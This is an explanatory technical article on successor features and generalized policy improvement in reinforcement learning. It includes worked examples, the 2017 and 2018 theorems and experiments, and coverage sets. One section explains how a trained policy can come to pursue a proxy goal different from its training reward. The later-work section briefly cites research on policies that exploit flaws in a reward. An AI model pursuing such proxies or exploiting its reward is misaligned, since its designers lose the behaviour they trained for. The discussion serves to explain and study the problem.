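# Successor features: separating what an agent predicts from what it is rewarded for

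## Rewards as weighted sums of features

Successor features are a technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from a numerical reward. The technique splits the value of an action into a prediction of what will follow from it, such as how much food and water, and a list of weights that set how much each of those things counts towards the reward. When only the weights change, the program can reuse the prediction. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues named the technique in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016). It builds on a 1993 paper on predicting future states and on work from the 2000s on agents whose preferences change.

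If many different rewards depend on the same few features, a program trained on them might develop a goal of its own that is built from those features but doesn't match any of the rewards.

### States, policies and values

A reinforcement learning agent, such as a robot controller or a game-playing program, acts in an environment step by step. At each step, the agent takes an action a in the current state s, the environment moves to a new state s′, and the agent receives a reward r, a single number. The dynamics are the rules, which may be probabilistic, for how actions change the state. They do not include the reward. A policy π maps states to actions.

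Later rewards count for less because each step of delay multiplies them by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 if it comes one step later and 0.81 if it comes two steps later. The action-value Q(s, a) of a policy is the discounted sum of rewards that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. An agent that knows these values can improve on the policy by taking the action with the highest value in every state.

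The sum that starts in one state contains the sum that starts in the next. Action-values therefore obey the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ · Q(s′, π(s′)) ]

Here E is the average over the possible outcomes of the step. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever the policy does next. Many learning methods use the equation as an update rule, moving the stored Q(s, a) a little towards the right-hand side after each step.

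### A world with food and water

A world of two rooms, with a discount of 0.9, is enough to put most of these ideas into numbers.

| Room | Action | Food | Water | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Left | 1 | 0 | episode ends |
| Start | Right | 0 | 1 | episode ends |
| Start | Middle | 0 | 0 | second room |
| Second room | A | 0.9 | 0 | episode ends |
| Second room | B | 0 | 0.9 | episode ends |
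| Second room | C | 0.7 | 0.7 | episode ends |

Suppose the reward is the amount of food, and water adds nothing to it. The best action in the second room is then A, worth 0.9, so Middle is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 at Start. Left is worth 1 and Right is worth 0, so the best policy goes Left.

Now suppose the reward is the amount of water. The doors have not moved, but the value of Left falls to 0 and the value of Right rises to 1. Middle stays at 0.81, but only by coincidence, because its value now comes from B. If food and water each count for half, Left and Right are both worth 0.5, C gives a reward of 0.7, and Middle has the highest value, 0.63.

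An agent that has stored only action-values cannot calculate the next set of these values from the previous one. The 0.81 for Middle is a total, so the agent cannot tell from it whether the reward came from food or water. It has to collect rewards again and let the new values spread backwards through its table.

Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates the problem with a corridor of three states, S1 to S3, that has an exit at each end and a reward of 1 for leaving at the bottom. The discount is again 0.9. The agent uses Q-learning, which updates each value towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. All values start at zero. The first episode changes only the value of moving down from S3, which becomes 1. The second raises the value of moving down from S2 to 0.9, and the third raises the value of moving down from S1 to 0.81. If the reward then moved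 to the top exit, the agent would need more episodes to learn the new values and unlearn the old ones, although the corridor itself had not changed. An agent that stores the dynamics can avoid these extra episodes, but it has to recompute its values by planning with the stored model.

### The reward as a weighted sum

To keep food and water apart, one writes the reward of a step as a weighted sum:

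r = φ · w

The vector φ holds the reward features, which are the quantities measured at each step and used to compute the reward. The vector w holds the reward weights, one number for each feature. In the two-room world, φ is the pair (food, water), so C has φ = (0.7, 0.7). With weights w = (0.5, 0.5), its reward is 0.35 + 0.35 = 0.7. A task is one setting of the weights in an environment whose dynamics stay fixed. For example, the task (1, 0) rewards only food, and the task (0, 1) rewards only water.

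*Learning All Optimal Policies with Multiple Criteria* (Barrett and Narayanan, 2008) uses a maze much like this one, in which guinea pigs run to stashes of hay and carrot. One stash holds 0.7 of hay and 0.4 of carrot. It is worth 0.7 to an animal that likes only hay, 0.4 to one that likes only carrot, and 0.55 to one that likes both equally. The weights can also be prices. Barreto and colleagues give the example of a producer whose production line stays the same while the prices of its goods change, so each new price list is a new w.

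The linear form does not by itself rule out any reward function. As Barreto and colleagues point out, one of the features may be the reward itself, with a weight of 1. Alternatively, each transition can have its own feature, and the weights are then a list of all the rewards. The two-room world has six transitions, so six such features can express any reward function, and five are enough if Middle never gives a reward.

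The restriction comes from using one small, fixed set of features for all tasks. Suppose an animal can use food only with an equal amount of water, so that its reward is the smaller of the two quantities. C then gives a reward of 0.7 and every other action gives zero. No weights on food and water can produce these rewards, because Left gives zero only if the weight on food is zero, Right gives zero only if the weight on water is zero, and with both weights at zero C gives zero too. One could add "the smaller of the two" as a third feature, but an agent that has learned to predict food and water separately would still have to learn to predict it. So when an agent is said to handle any reward of the form φ · w, the range of rewards this covers depends on the features in φ.

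### Dayan's successor representation

The idea of storing predictions instead of values goes back to *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning* (Dayan, 1993). Dayan proposed that whether something learned about one state carries over to another should depend on how similar the states' successors are. The successor representation quantifies this by listing, for each state, the expected discounted number of future visits to every state under a given policy, counting the current moment as a visit.

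In Murphy's corridor, an agent that starts in S1 and follows a policy of always moving down reaches S2 after one step and S3 after two, and then leaves.

| From | Visits to S1 | Visits to S2 | Visits to S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| S2 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| S3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If M is this table and R(s′) is the reward collected in state s′, the value of a state is a sum over its row. *Accounting for multiscale processing in adaptive real-world decision-making via the hippocampus*, a neuroscience paper, gives the formula as follows:

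V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) · R(s′)

With a reward of 1 in S3 and none elsewhere, the three states have the values 0.81, 0.9 and 1, which Q-learning took three episodes to learn. If the reward moves to S2, the middle column gives the new values, 0.9, 1 and 0. The agent does not need to go through the corridor again, as long as it knows where the reward now is.

The agent can learn the table in much the same way as it learns values. The row for S1 is one visit to S1 plus 0.9 times the row for S2, which is the Bellman equation with visits in place of rewards. Dayan showed that temporal difference learning, the family of step-by-step update methods that includes Q-learning, can learn such a representation, and he illustrated the result with a navigation task. Neuroscientists have since taken up the idea. *Learning predictive cognitive maps with spiking neurons during behavior and replays* cites recent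 evidence that the hippocampus, a brain region long associated with mental maps, learns a representation of this kind.

The successor representation is seriously limited because every number in the table depends on the policy. Suppose the reward moves to the top exit. An agent that always moves down never gets there, so the table yields a value of zero for every state. Those values are correct for the old policy, but they don't show that walking up would earn the reward. The table therefore allows quick re-evaluation of the old policy under a new reward, but it doesn't provide the best policy for that reward. Barreto and colleagues address this by storing several policies and choosing among them in each state, a step they call generalized policy improvement.

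Size is also a problem, because the table needs an entry for every pair of states. Successor features replace the count of visits with the expected discounted sum of each reward feature. In the two-room world, that takes two numbers per action, no matter how many rooms are added. Barreto and colleagues treat Dayan's scheme as essentially the special case in which every possible transition has its own feature.

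### Early work on changing preferences

Dayan's paper left open what an agent should do when its preferences keep changing. Natarajan and Tadepalli (2005), in *Dynamic Preferences in Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent with several objectives whose relative importance varies over time. They expressed importance as numeric weights, as in φ · w. There are infinitely many possible weight vectors, but they argued that a small number of optimal policies may cover them well. Their agent stores a finite set of policies, picks a suitable one when the weights change, and improves it from there. They tested the method on network routing and on a version of Buridan's ass, the fable about a donkey that starves between two equally good heaps of hay.

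The reuse is possible because, as Barrett and Narayanan describe the method, the agent stores its values as vectors with one component per objective, and can compute new totals from them when the weights change. The method was tabular, however, with a separate entry for each state. In *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Abels, Roijers and colleagues (2019) judged it infeasible for problems that need function approximation, which use a neural network or similar device to estimate values when there are too many states to list.

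Mehta, Natarajan and colleagues (2008), in *Transfer in Variable-Reward Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, applied the same idea to transfer, the use of experience from old tasks to speed up learning in a new one. Their tasks share dynamics and differ only in the weights on a common set of reward features. In an undated shorter paper of the same title, Mehta and colleagues tested the approach on a simplified strategy game in which a peasant gathers gold and wood and fights off enemies. When given new weights, the agent starts learning from the stored policy that scores best under them. It keeps the new policy only if the improvement exceeds a threshold.

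The results in the shorter paper were mixed. One learner, which broke the game into subtasks such as walking to a place, learned a new task very quickly after practice on a single set of weights. A learner with one undivided value function did worse at first because its starting policy slowed it down on the new weights. Some of the benefit did not depend on stored policies, since both learners also did better in a control experiment where Mehta and colleagues let them keep only their learned model of the dynamics. The 2008 paper reports significant transfer with and without subtasks, though more with them.

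When the weights change, these agents choose one stored policy and then train it further. Mehta and colleagues also measured each policy by its average reward per unit of time. This gave them a single score for the whole policy, so they had no reason to compare policies in each state.

### The training reward and the learned goal

In this literature, "goal" usually refers to the reward. Barreto and colleagues, for instance, say that tasks differ essentially in the agent's goal, by which they mean the weights w. This usage does little harm for an agent that stores w separately and computes its choices from it, because anyone can read the weights and changing them changes the behaviour.

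Many policies have no separate component that one could identify as w. For example, training may adjust a neural network until it maps states to actions that earn a high reward, without representing w separately. The designers choose the reward used in training. The trained policy's goal, if it has one, is whatever its behaviour steers towards, including in situations that never came up in training. High reward during training is evidence that the reward and the goal agree in the training situations, but they may differ in others.

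A proxy is something a policy pursues because it went together with reward in training, though it is not the reward. Suppose training in the two-room world always uses the task (1, 0), so that only food counts, and the policy learns to go Left. It may have learned to seek food or to go left, since both earn the full reward of 1 in every episode. We can tell which by swapping what is behind the two doors and letting the policy see the change. A policy that seeks food will then go Right, while one that has learned a direction as its proxy will still go Left and end up with water.

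Varying the weights during training would remove this proxy, because going left earns nothing when only water counts. But it would not remove everything that tends to accompany reward. If no weight is negative, extra food or water never lowers the reward on any task, so a policy could learn to pursue both for their own sake, even when one of them is worth nothing.

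## The 2017 agent that reused policies when rewards changed

Barreto and colleagues at DeepMind presented their 2016 paper at the NIPS machine learning conference in December 2017. They wanted an agent that performs well on a new task before training on it. Their agent stores successor features for every policy it has learned and uses them to calculate each policy's value under the new task's reward weights.

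### From rewards to successor features

Suppose an agent takes action a in state s and follows a fixed policy π from then on. Let r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on be the rewards of the successive steps, beginning with the step for a itself, and let φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ be the reward features of the same steps. The action-value is the expected discounted sum of the rewards:

Q(s, a) = E[ r₁ + γ · r₂ + γ² · r₃ + … ]

Each reward is a weighted sum of features, so φ · w can replace r in every term:

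Q(s, a) = E[ φ₁ · w + γ · φ₂ · w + γ² · φ₃ · w + … ]

The weights are constants and are the same at every step. They can therefore move outside both the sum and the average:

Q(s, a) = E[ φ₁ + γ · φ₂ + γ² · φ₃ + … ] · w

What remains in the brackets contains no reward and no weights. Its average is the vector of successor features, ψ(s, a), so the action-value is a single inner product:

Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w

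The third line holds only if the weights and the policy stay fixed over the whole sum. The rewards may be noisy, as long as φ · w gives their average.

Like Dayan's table of visits, ψ obeys a Bellman equation, here with the reward features in the place of the reward:

ψ(s, a) = E[ φ + γ · ψ(s′, π(s′)) ]

Any reinforcement learning method that can learn action-values can therefore learn ψ, one component at a time. In the two-room world, the food policy, stored for the task (1, 0), goes Left at Start and takes A in the second room. The water policy, stored for (0, 1), goes Right at Start and takes B in the second room. With a discount of 0.9, their successor features are as follows.

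| Room | Action | ψ under the food policy | ψ under the water policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Left | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Start | Right | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Start | Middle | (0.81, 0) | (0, 0.81) |
| Second room | A | (0.9, 0) | (0.9, 0) |
| Second room | B | (0, 0.9) | (0, 0.9) |
| Second room | C | (0.7, 0.7) | (0.7, 0.7) |

The two columns differ only for Middle, because every other action ends the episode before the policy makes another choice. Middle gives no food or water itself, so its successor features are 0.9 times those of the next action, which is A for the food policy and B for the water policy.

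If the weights change to (0.5, 0.5), the value of Middle under the food policy becomes 0.81 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.405. With d reward features, this calculation takes d multiplications and d − 1 additions per action for each stored policy, and the agent needs no new experience of the environment. Barreto and colleagues acknowledge that without successor features, re-evaluating a set of old policies that may all be mediocre on the new task would make little sense. The agent could use the same effort to improve one policy several times.

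### Learning the weights by regression

The calculation needs the new w, which the agent may have to work out from the rewards it receives. At each step it observes the features φ and the reward r, so it can fit w by regression, choosing the weights that make the squared error (r − φ · w)² as small as possible on average. Barreto and colleagues do this step by step with the update

w ← w + α · (r − φ · w) · φ

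where α is a small learning rate. Suppose the true weights are (0.5, 0.5), the agent's estimate is (0, 0) and α is 0.5. The agent takes C, predicts a reward of 0 and receives 0.7. Both weights rise by 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.245.

To learn the weights, an agent needs rewards from sufficiently varied steps. C always gives equal amounts of food and water, so the agent can learn from its reward only that the two weights add up to 1. An agent that kept the estimate (1, 0) from an earlier task would predict C's reward correctly, so visits to C would never lead it to fix the estimate. One visit to Left and one to Right would determine both weights.

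Regression is much easier than learning action-values from scratch because it only has to fit the reward at each step. The agent needs to see a reward only once or a few times, since ψ already encodes which actions lead to it.

### Generalized policy improvement

Richard Bellman's policy improvement theorem guarantees that taking the highest-valued action in every state never makes a single policy worse. Generalized policy improvement (GPI) extends the rule to several stored policies:

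π(s) = the action a with the highest value of maxᵢ Qᵢ(s, a)

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the value, under the current weights, of taking action a and then following stored policy i. In the second room, the new task's weights (0.5, 0.5) make A and B worth 0.45 each and C worth 0.7. GPI picks C, while the food policy would have picked A and the water policy B.

Neither stored policy ever takes C, but the agent can still value it because ψ covers every action the agent might take before following a stored policy. One stored policy would have been enough in this room, since C ends the episode and is worth 0.7 regardless of which policy would have come next. Having several policies helps when later choices affect the reward. Under the weights (0, 1), for example, Middle is worth nothing if the agent follows the food policy in the second room and 0.81 if it follows the water policy, and GPI uses the higher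 value. But GPI does not account for switching again later, so from Start on the task (0.5, 0.5) the agent still goes Left or Right and misses C.

The first theorem in the paper guarantees that GPI does no worse than any stored policy, apart from a penalty for errors in the estimates. If every estimated value is within ε of the true one, then for every state and action

Q_GPI(s, a) ≥ maxᵢ Qᵢ(s, a) − 2ε / (1 − γ)

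With γ = 0.9, the penalty is 20ε, so errors of up to 0.01 give a penalty of at most 0.2. Barreto and colleagues note that the penalty is the same as in the ordinary single-policy case.

The proof is easiest to follow with exact values. Qmax(s, a) is the highest value of action a in state s under any stored policy. Applying the GPI policy's Bellman update to Qmax gives E[ r + γ · max_b Qmax(s′, b) ], because GPI takes the action b with the highest Qmax in s′. The value stored policy i assigns to its own action in s′ cannot exceed this maximum, so the result is at least E[ r + γ · Qᵢ(s′, πᵢ(s′)) ], which is Qᵢ(s, a). Since this holds for every i, the update cannot lower Qmax anywhere.

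Repeating the update cannot lower it either, because larger values on the right of the Bellman equation produce larger values on the left. The repeated updates converge to the true values of the GPI policy, which are therefore at least Qmax. With approximate values, each update can lose up to (1 + γ)ε. After discounting, these losses add up to at most (1 + γ)ε / (1 − γ), and the gap between the estimated and the true maximum adds at most another ε, for a total of 2ε / (1 − γ).

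GPI can produce a policy strictly better than every stored one if different policies are best in different states. It adds nothing when an agent learns a single task in the usual way, because each new policy is at least as good as the last and the older ones can be discarded. Barreto and colleagues consider it useful when an agent evaluates many policies in parallel or when the task changes. A reviewer of their paper remarked that the GPI theorem is closely related to point-based value iteration, a planning method for agents that cannot observe the full state, and holds for the same reasons. The theorem does not depend on successor features. *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (2018) treats successor features as an efficient way to evaluate old policies on a new task, and GPI as a separate idea for combining those policies.

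### A bound based on the nearest trained task

The first theorem compares GPI only with the stored policies, which may all be poor. The second compares it with the best possible policy for the new task. It assumes that each stored policy j is optimal for its own weights wⱼ:

Q*(s, a) − Q_GPI(s, a) ≤ 2 / (1 − γ) · ( φ_max · minⱼ ‖w − wⱼ‖ + ε )

Q* is the optimal action-value on the new task, ‖w − wⱼ‖ is the distance between the new weights and those of policy j, and φ_max is the length of the longest feature vector any step can produce. If the agent has already solved a task with nearly the same weights, it cannot fall far short of optimal on the new one.

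To see why, let δ be the largest difference between the rewards that the two tasks give for the same step. Over a discounted future, a policy's returns on the two tasks differ by at most δ / (1 − γ). The best return on the new task can exceed the best return on the old one by at most that amount, and policy j can lose at most the same amount when it moves to the new task. Policy j is therefore within 2δ / (1 − γ) of the optimum. The reward difference at each step is φ · (w − wⱼ), whose size is at most φ_max times the distance between w and wⱼ. GPI does at least as well as every policy j, so the bound holds for the one whose weights wⱼ are closest to w.

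The two-room world shows how loose this bound can be. The longest feature vectors, those of Left and Right, have length 1. The distance from (0.5, 0.5) to either trained task is √0.5, or about 0.71. With γ = 0.9 and exact values, the theorem limits the loss to 20 × 0.71, or about 14. But every policy earns between 0 and 0.7 on this task, so the loss cannot exceed 0.7. In the second room, the loss is zero.

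The bound is loose mainly because the factor 1 / (1 − γ) = 10 allows for a difference in reward at every step forever. Episodes in this world last at most two steps, so the factor can be reduced to 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. The largest one-step difference is 0.5, for Left or Right. These two changes reduce the bound to 2 × 1.9 × 0.5 = 1.9, which is still more than the agent could lose.

Barreto and colleagues use the theorem to suggest how an agent could choose which policies to keep. It could save a new policy only if its weights are far enough from those of every policy in the library, or replace the nearest one when memory runs out. They also suggest that an agent could guarantee good performance on any task by covering the space of weights with balls of a suitable radius, each centred on a trained task. In the two-room world, guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.1 would require a trained task within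 0.005 of every task, which means about 140 policies for the tasks between (1, 0) and (0, 1) alone.

Because the bound depends only on the nearest trained task, the same reviewer asked whether the agent could use only that task's policy from the start. Later experiments suggest that this would work less well. In *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features*, Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022) compared GPI with an agent that picks the one stored policy with the highest expected return and follows it throughout. Zahavy and colleagues had already proved that GPI is never worse than this. In a simulated arm-reaching task, Alegre and colleagues found that GPI was significantly better until the library held about five policies.

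### Four rooms and 250 tasks

The first experiment takes place in a square area divided into four rooms. The agent starts in one room and has to reach a goal in the farthest one. On the way it can pick up twelve objects of three classes by passing over them. The goal always gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, after which the objects reappear. Each class has its own reward, between −1 and 1, so the agent should collect some objects and avoid others.

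Barreto and colleagues drew new rewards for the three object classes at random from [−1, 1]³ every 20,000 steps, for 250 tasks in all. The discount was 0.95. The exact φ had four components, one for each object class and one for the goal. Each component was 1 when the agent was on an object of that class or on the goal, respectively, and 0 otherwise. The agents received a signal when the task changed, and the weights stayed constant within each task, so the experiment did not test learning under continually drifting weights.

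The agent is called SFQL because it learns successor features by a method similar to Q-learning. Each time the rewards changed, it stored the current ψ and started a new one from a copy. It kept the old weights with each stored ψ so that it could keep refining that ψ for its own policy. The first baseline was plain Q-learning, which started from scratch on every task because that worked better than keeping the old values. The second, PRQL, was a version of probabilistic policy reuse, an earlier transfer method by Fernández and colleagues. At the start of each episode, PRQL draws one policy from its library, favouring those that have scored well. If it draws an old policy, it follows that policy at some steps and the one it is currently learning at others.

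Over 30 runs, PRQL earned around 100% more per task than Q-learning, and SFQL earned over 100% more than PRQL, or at least about four times as much as Q-learning. The comparison used the best of 3 parameter settings for Q-learning, 27 for PRQL and 9 for SFQL. SFQL's advantage began to appear in the second task and was clear from the third, which suggests that it came from transfer and not just from learning each task better.

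Another version of SFQL had to learn its own features. Barreto and colleagues collected data with Q-learning during the first 20 tasks and used it to train a small neural network with one output for each task's reward. All the outputs shared the same hidden units, whose activations became φ. Because almost all steps had no reward, they discarded three quarters of the unrewarded ones to make the data less lopsided. This agent earned nothing in the first 20 tasks, but afterwards it reached good performance faster than the agent with the exact features. The researchers suggest this may be because the exact features are zero except when the agent touches an object or the goal, while the learned ones are active almost everywhere and so give ψ something to learn from at nearly every step.

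The learned features are less impressive than they may sound, because the network's inputs made them easy to learn. The inputs included a list of the objects the agent had already collected, and comparing the lists before and after a step shows which object the agent just picked up.

Barreto and colleagues also repeated the experiment with GPI turned off, so that SFQL used only the ψ it was currently learning. It still did better than PRQL at first, probably because it separates the reward from the predictions and because the ψ from the last task is a reasonable starting point for the next. Eventually the two methods performed equally well. With GPI on, SFQL stayed ahead, so the lasting part of the gain seems to come from combining several policies. The agent had a good estimate of the reward after only 200 steps of a new task, or 1% of its length, and the stored policies then gave it useful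 values even though it had barely begun to learn a new ψ.

In a further test they added 15 worthless objects from six new classes, which raised the number of features from four to ten, and added random noise to every feature. Both changes reduced performance gradually, and their effects were roughly additive. An agent can therefore predict some things irrelevant to the reward and still keep some of the method's benefit. The reviewer who had asked about the nearest policy also asked how badly the method fails with a large number of features, which a test with ten features does not settle.

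### Reaching for untrained targets

The second experiment used a simulated robot arm with two joints. Each task was to move the tip of the arm to one of twelve targets, and the agents trained on only four of them, for 200,000 steps each. The reward was 1 minus the distance from the tip to the target, and the discount was 0.9. The agents used neural networks in place of the first experiment's simpler estimates. The baseline was DQN, which combines Q-learning with a deep network, and it received the coordinates of the current target.

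The agent with successor features, SFDQN, quickly came close to optimal performance on each target it trained on. Its performance on all the other targets improved at the same time, including the eight it never trained on. Barreto and colleagues scored performance on a scale where 0 is the level of an untrained agent and 1 is the level of a separate DQN agent that has finished training on that target.

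The eight test targets were only partly new to the agent. SFDQN had not practised a policy for any of them, but its φ had twelve components, one for the distance to each target. So while training on the first four, it also learned to predict how close each policy would bring it to the other eight. The weights were 1 for the current target and 0 for the others, and the experimenters supplied them, so the agent did not have to find them by regression.

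The predictions for those eight targets had no effect on the agent's choices during training because their weights were zero. When a test task gave one of the targets a weight of 1, the same predictions guided the arm. For this agent, at least, predicting a feature is no evidence of pursuing it, because the weights w determine which features it pursues.

The second theorem cannot explain the transfer in this experiment. Any two different lists with a single 1 are √2 apart, however far apart the targets are. Since φ_max is at least 1 here, the bound on the loss is at least 20 × 1.41, or about 28. The rewards never exceed 1, so with this discount no policy can be worth more than 10. The reviewer also raised the general point that it was unclear how easily one could find features that put similar tasks close together, a difficulty that seemed fundamental to reinforcement learning.

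### Rewards outside the span of the features

Both theorems suppose that someone has a φ that fits the rewards. Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2018), in *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*, relaxed this condition. Let r be any reward function for the same environment, and let rᵢ be a reward that the features can express, ideally the one closest to r. If the agent uses GPI as though the reward were rᵢ, its loss under the true reward is at most

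2 / (1 − γ) · ( max |r − rᵢ| + minⱼ max |rᵢ − rⱼ| + ε )

Each "max" is the largest difference over all states and actions. The first term measures how far the true reward is from anything the features can express. If the features can express the reward exactly, this term is zero, which leaves the earlier bound with differences in reward instead of distances between weights.

For example, the animal that can use food only with an equal amount of water gets a reward of 0.7 for C and zero for everything else. The linear reward with the smallest maximum error gives food and water a weight of about 0.29 each. It gives 0.41 for C, which is 0.29 too low, and 0.29 for Left and Right, which is 0.29 too high. C still gets more than A and B, which get 0.26 each, so GPI makes the right choice in the second room. The guarantee is again very weak. The nearest trained reward differs from the linear one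 by up to 0.71, so the bound on the loss is 20 × (0.29 + 0.71) = 20, although the loss cannot exceed 0.7.

Barreto and colleagues also proposed a simpler way to obtain features, by using the rewards of some training tasks, called base tasks, as the features. Suppose the base tasks in the two-room world are (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5). The first reward is the food, and the second is half the food plus half the water. Twice the second minus the first is the water, so the task (0, 1) has the weights (−1, 2) on these new features. In general, if there are as many linearly independent base tasks as original features, any weighted sum of the original features is also a weighted sum of the base rewards.

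Each component of ψ is then an ordinary action-value, the value of one stored policy on one base task. This avoids the instability that Barreto and colleagues found when an agent learned φ and ψ at the same time. Such an agent has to predict sums of features that keep changing, while the data from which it learns φ depend on its changing policies. Rewards can be observed from the start, so the agent can learn the values of its policies from the observed rewards while it separately learns to predict those rewards.

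The test environment was a three-dimensional room built with DeepMind Lab, a platform for first-person environments. The agent saw only an 84 × 84 pixel image from its own position. The room held five each of televisions, balls, hats and balloons, and whenever the agent picked up an object, another of the same type appeared somewhere else. Each task consisted of four numbers, one reward for each type of object. The base tasks had only positive rewards. Of the nine test tasks, some had only positive rewards, some had only negative rewards and some had both.

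One version of the agent stopped learning policies after the base tasks and fitted only the reward weights w on each test task. It performed very well almost at once. The baselines learned each test task by Q-learning, with or without help from the network trained on the base tasks. They needed far longer, though on some tasks they eventually equalled or overtook the first version. A second version started from the same stored policies and also learned a new one for the current task. It outperformed the other methods on almost all tasks. When all the rewards were positive, it kept switching among the old policies and gained virtually nothing from the new one. On tasks with negative rewards, it came to rely mainly on the new policy and eventually did better than the first version.

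To test rewards outside the span, the researchers trained the agent on base tasks that always gave the third and fourth types of object the same reward, so no weighting of the base rewards could give the two types different rewards. On test tasks where their rewards differed, performance fell in some cases, but the effect was generally not strong.

An agent that can express a reward may still lack a good policy for it. Barreto and colleagues imagine the same base tasks with every positive reward made negative. The new rewards can express exactly the same range of tasks, but the best policy on every base task is now to stand still. An agent using GPI over a library of such policies is unlikely to collect anything when an object becomes valuable. It would do badly even with the correct weights, because what it can do on a new task depends on the rewards for which it learned its old policies.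 They left open how to choose base tasks that produce a good "behavioural basis".

### Later work

The 2017 and 2018 experiments are small by current standards, but researchers still use both the method and its theorems. *Full-Gradient Successor Feature Learning for Multi-Task Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) changes how the agent learns its successor features but still relies mainly on GPI over a library of policies for transfer. *Successor Features for Transfer in Alternating Markov Games* (2025) adapts the approach to games in which two players take turns, again with a guarantee that the combined policy does no worse than the stored ones. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) addresses policies that exploit flaws in a reward and relates its assumption of linear rewards to the 2017 and 2018 papers.

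*Robust Successor Features* (Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the requirement that the dynamics stay the same. It describes the dynamics, like the reward, as a weighted sum of fixed features. It also extends the second theorem with terms that grow as the old and new dynamics diverge, and the result reduces to the 2017 bound when the two are the same. In a grid world with unfamiliar combinations of reward and dynamics, the new agent reached a policy accuracy of 93.6%, compared with 86.7% for a successor-feature method designed for changes of reward alone. A version of the new agent trained with varied dynamics but a fixed reward reached 91.3%, so most of the improvement in this test came from varying the dynamics.

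Dependence on old policies has remained the main weakness. *State2vec* (2019) notes that if the earlier tasks all differ greatly from the new one, the GPI policy will be far from optimal. Borsa and colleagues responded in 2019 by training a single network to predict successor features for many policies, including ones the agent had not stored. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists two limitations of successor features and their variants: someone has to define the reward features in advance, and the method does not directly yield an optimal policy for an arbitrary new reward.

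Alegre and colleagues connected this problem to older research on multiple objectives. If each reward feature counts as an objective, ψ is exactly the vector of values that a multi-objective agent would learn. They wanted to work out which tasks an agent should train on so that GPI gives an optimal policy for every setting of the weights. Their benchmarks included versions of the four-room and arm-reaching environments.

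## How many stored policies cover every reward weighting

Successor features separate predictions from reward weights only while the policy stays fixed. Each ψ is computed for one stored policy, which the agent learned for a particular set of weights. GPI can therefore do as well as every stored policy and still miss the best policy for new weights.

### What GPI misses from Start

In the two-room world, an agent that has stored only the food and water policies goes Left or Right from Start when food and water each have a weight of 0.5. It earns 0.5, although Middle followed by C would earn 0.63.

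The values at Start don't include this because the stored ψ for Middle adds up the features that follow when an old policy makes the next choice, and neither old policy takes C. The library therefore contains (0.81, 0) and (0, 0.81) for Middle, but not (0.63, 0.63).

With these two policies, GPI never goes Middle on any task that rewards food, water or both, because Middle is worth 0.81 times the larger weight, while the better of Left and Right is worth the full weight.

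The agent could fix this by learning a new ψ for the GPI policy. That policy takes C in the second room, so the entry for Middle would become 0.9 × (0.7, 0.7) = (0.63, 0.63), and another round of improvement would select Middle. But learning this ψ requires either new experience, including visits to a room that the GPI policy avoids, or a model of the dynamics.

### The 2017 objection

Lehnert, Tellex and Littman (2017), in *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, argued that this dependence on the policy is a fundamental limit. Their counterexample uses two environments with the same transitions and slightly different rewards. The optimal policies differ in one state, which changes ψ in the state before it. The same happens in the two-room world when the best choice in the second room changes from A to C. They concluded that a ψ learned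 for one optimal policy can only serve as a starting point in the search for another.

In tests on a 10 × 10 grid, an agent with a single ψ had to reach a goal cell. Keeping the old ψ helped considerably when the goal moved by one cell. When the goal then moved from corner to corner every 100 episodes, the agent needed an average of 34.5 steps per episode, compared with 99.5 for a similar learner that stored only action-values.

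The agent explored heavily in that test, though. After each change, it went back to choosing actions at random, then gradually reduced the randomness to 10% of steps. When Lehnert and colleagues kept the randomness at 30% throughout, the agent learned the first goal but reached the 200-step limit on the next one. It did well again only when the goal was similar to the first.

This agent had no library, so GPI had no policies to choose from. An agent that kept one policy for each corner could switch to the right one as soon as it had learned the new weights, much as the 2018 agent of Barreto and colleagues did with its library. But the library needs an optimal policy for every weighting to fully answer the objection for linear rewards.

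### Coverage sets

The infinitely many weightings may share a small number of optimal policies. Let the weights be w = (t, 1 − t), where t is the weight on food. Each policy's value from Start is ψ · w, which is a straight line in t. The best policies are as follows.

| Weight on food, t | Best policy from Start | Value |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.37 | Right | 1 − t |
| 0.37 to 0.63 | Middle, then C | 0.63 |
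| above 0.63 | Left | t |

The best achievable value is the highest of these lines at each t. It falls from 1 to 0.63, stays flat, and rises back to 1. The maximum of several straight lines is convex and piecewise linear. With more features, the lines become planes.

A coverage set is a set of policies that contains an optimal one for every allowed setting of the weights. The three policies in the table form one. Researchers usually call it a convex coverage set, and *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) distinguishes it from the convex hull, which contains every policy that is optimal for some weights. The two-room world has nine policies, with three choices in each room. Three go Left and differ only in what they would do in the second room, which they never reach, and three go Right in the same way. With the policy that chooses Middle and then C, that makes seven policies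 in the convex hull, but the agent needs only three.

The bound based on the nearest trained task required about 140 policies to keep the loss below 0.1, but three policies reduce the loss to zero because each remains optimal over a wide range of weights.

The size of the set also depends on which weights are allowed. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change which policies are optimal, so weights that are all positive or zero can be required to add up to 1. But this scaling can't make a negative weight positive. If food and water could both be harmful, the best plan might be to go Middle and take A or B, which delays the harm and makes it slightly smaller. The coverage set would then need five policies.

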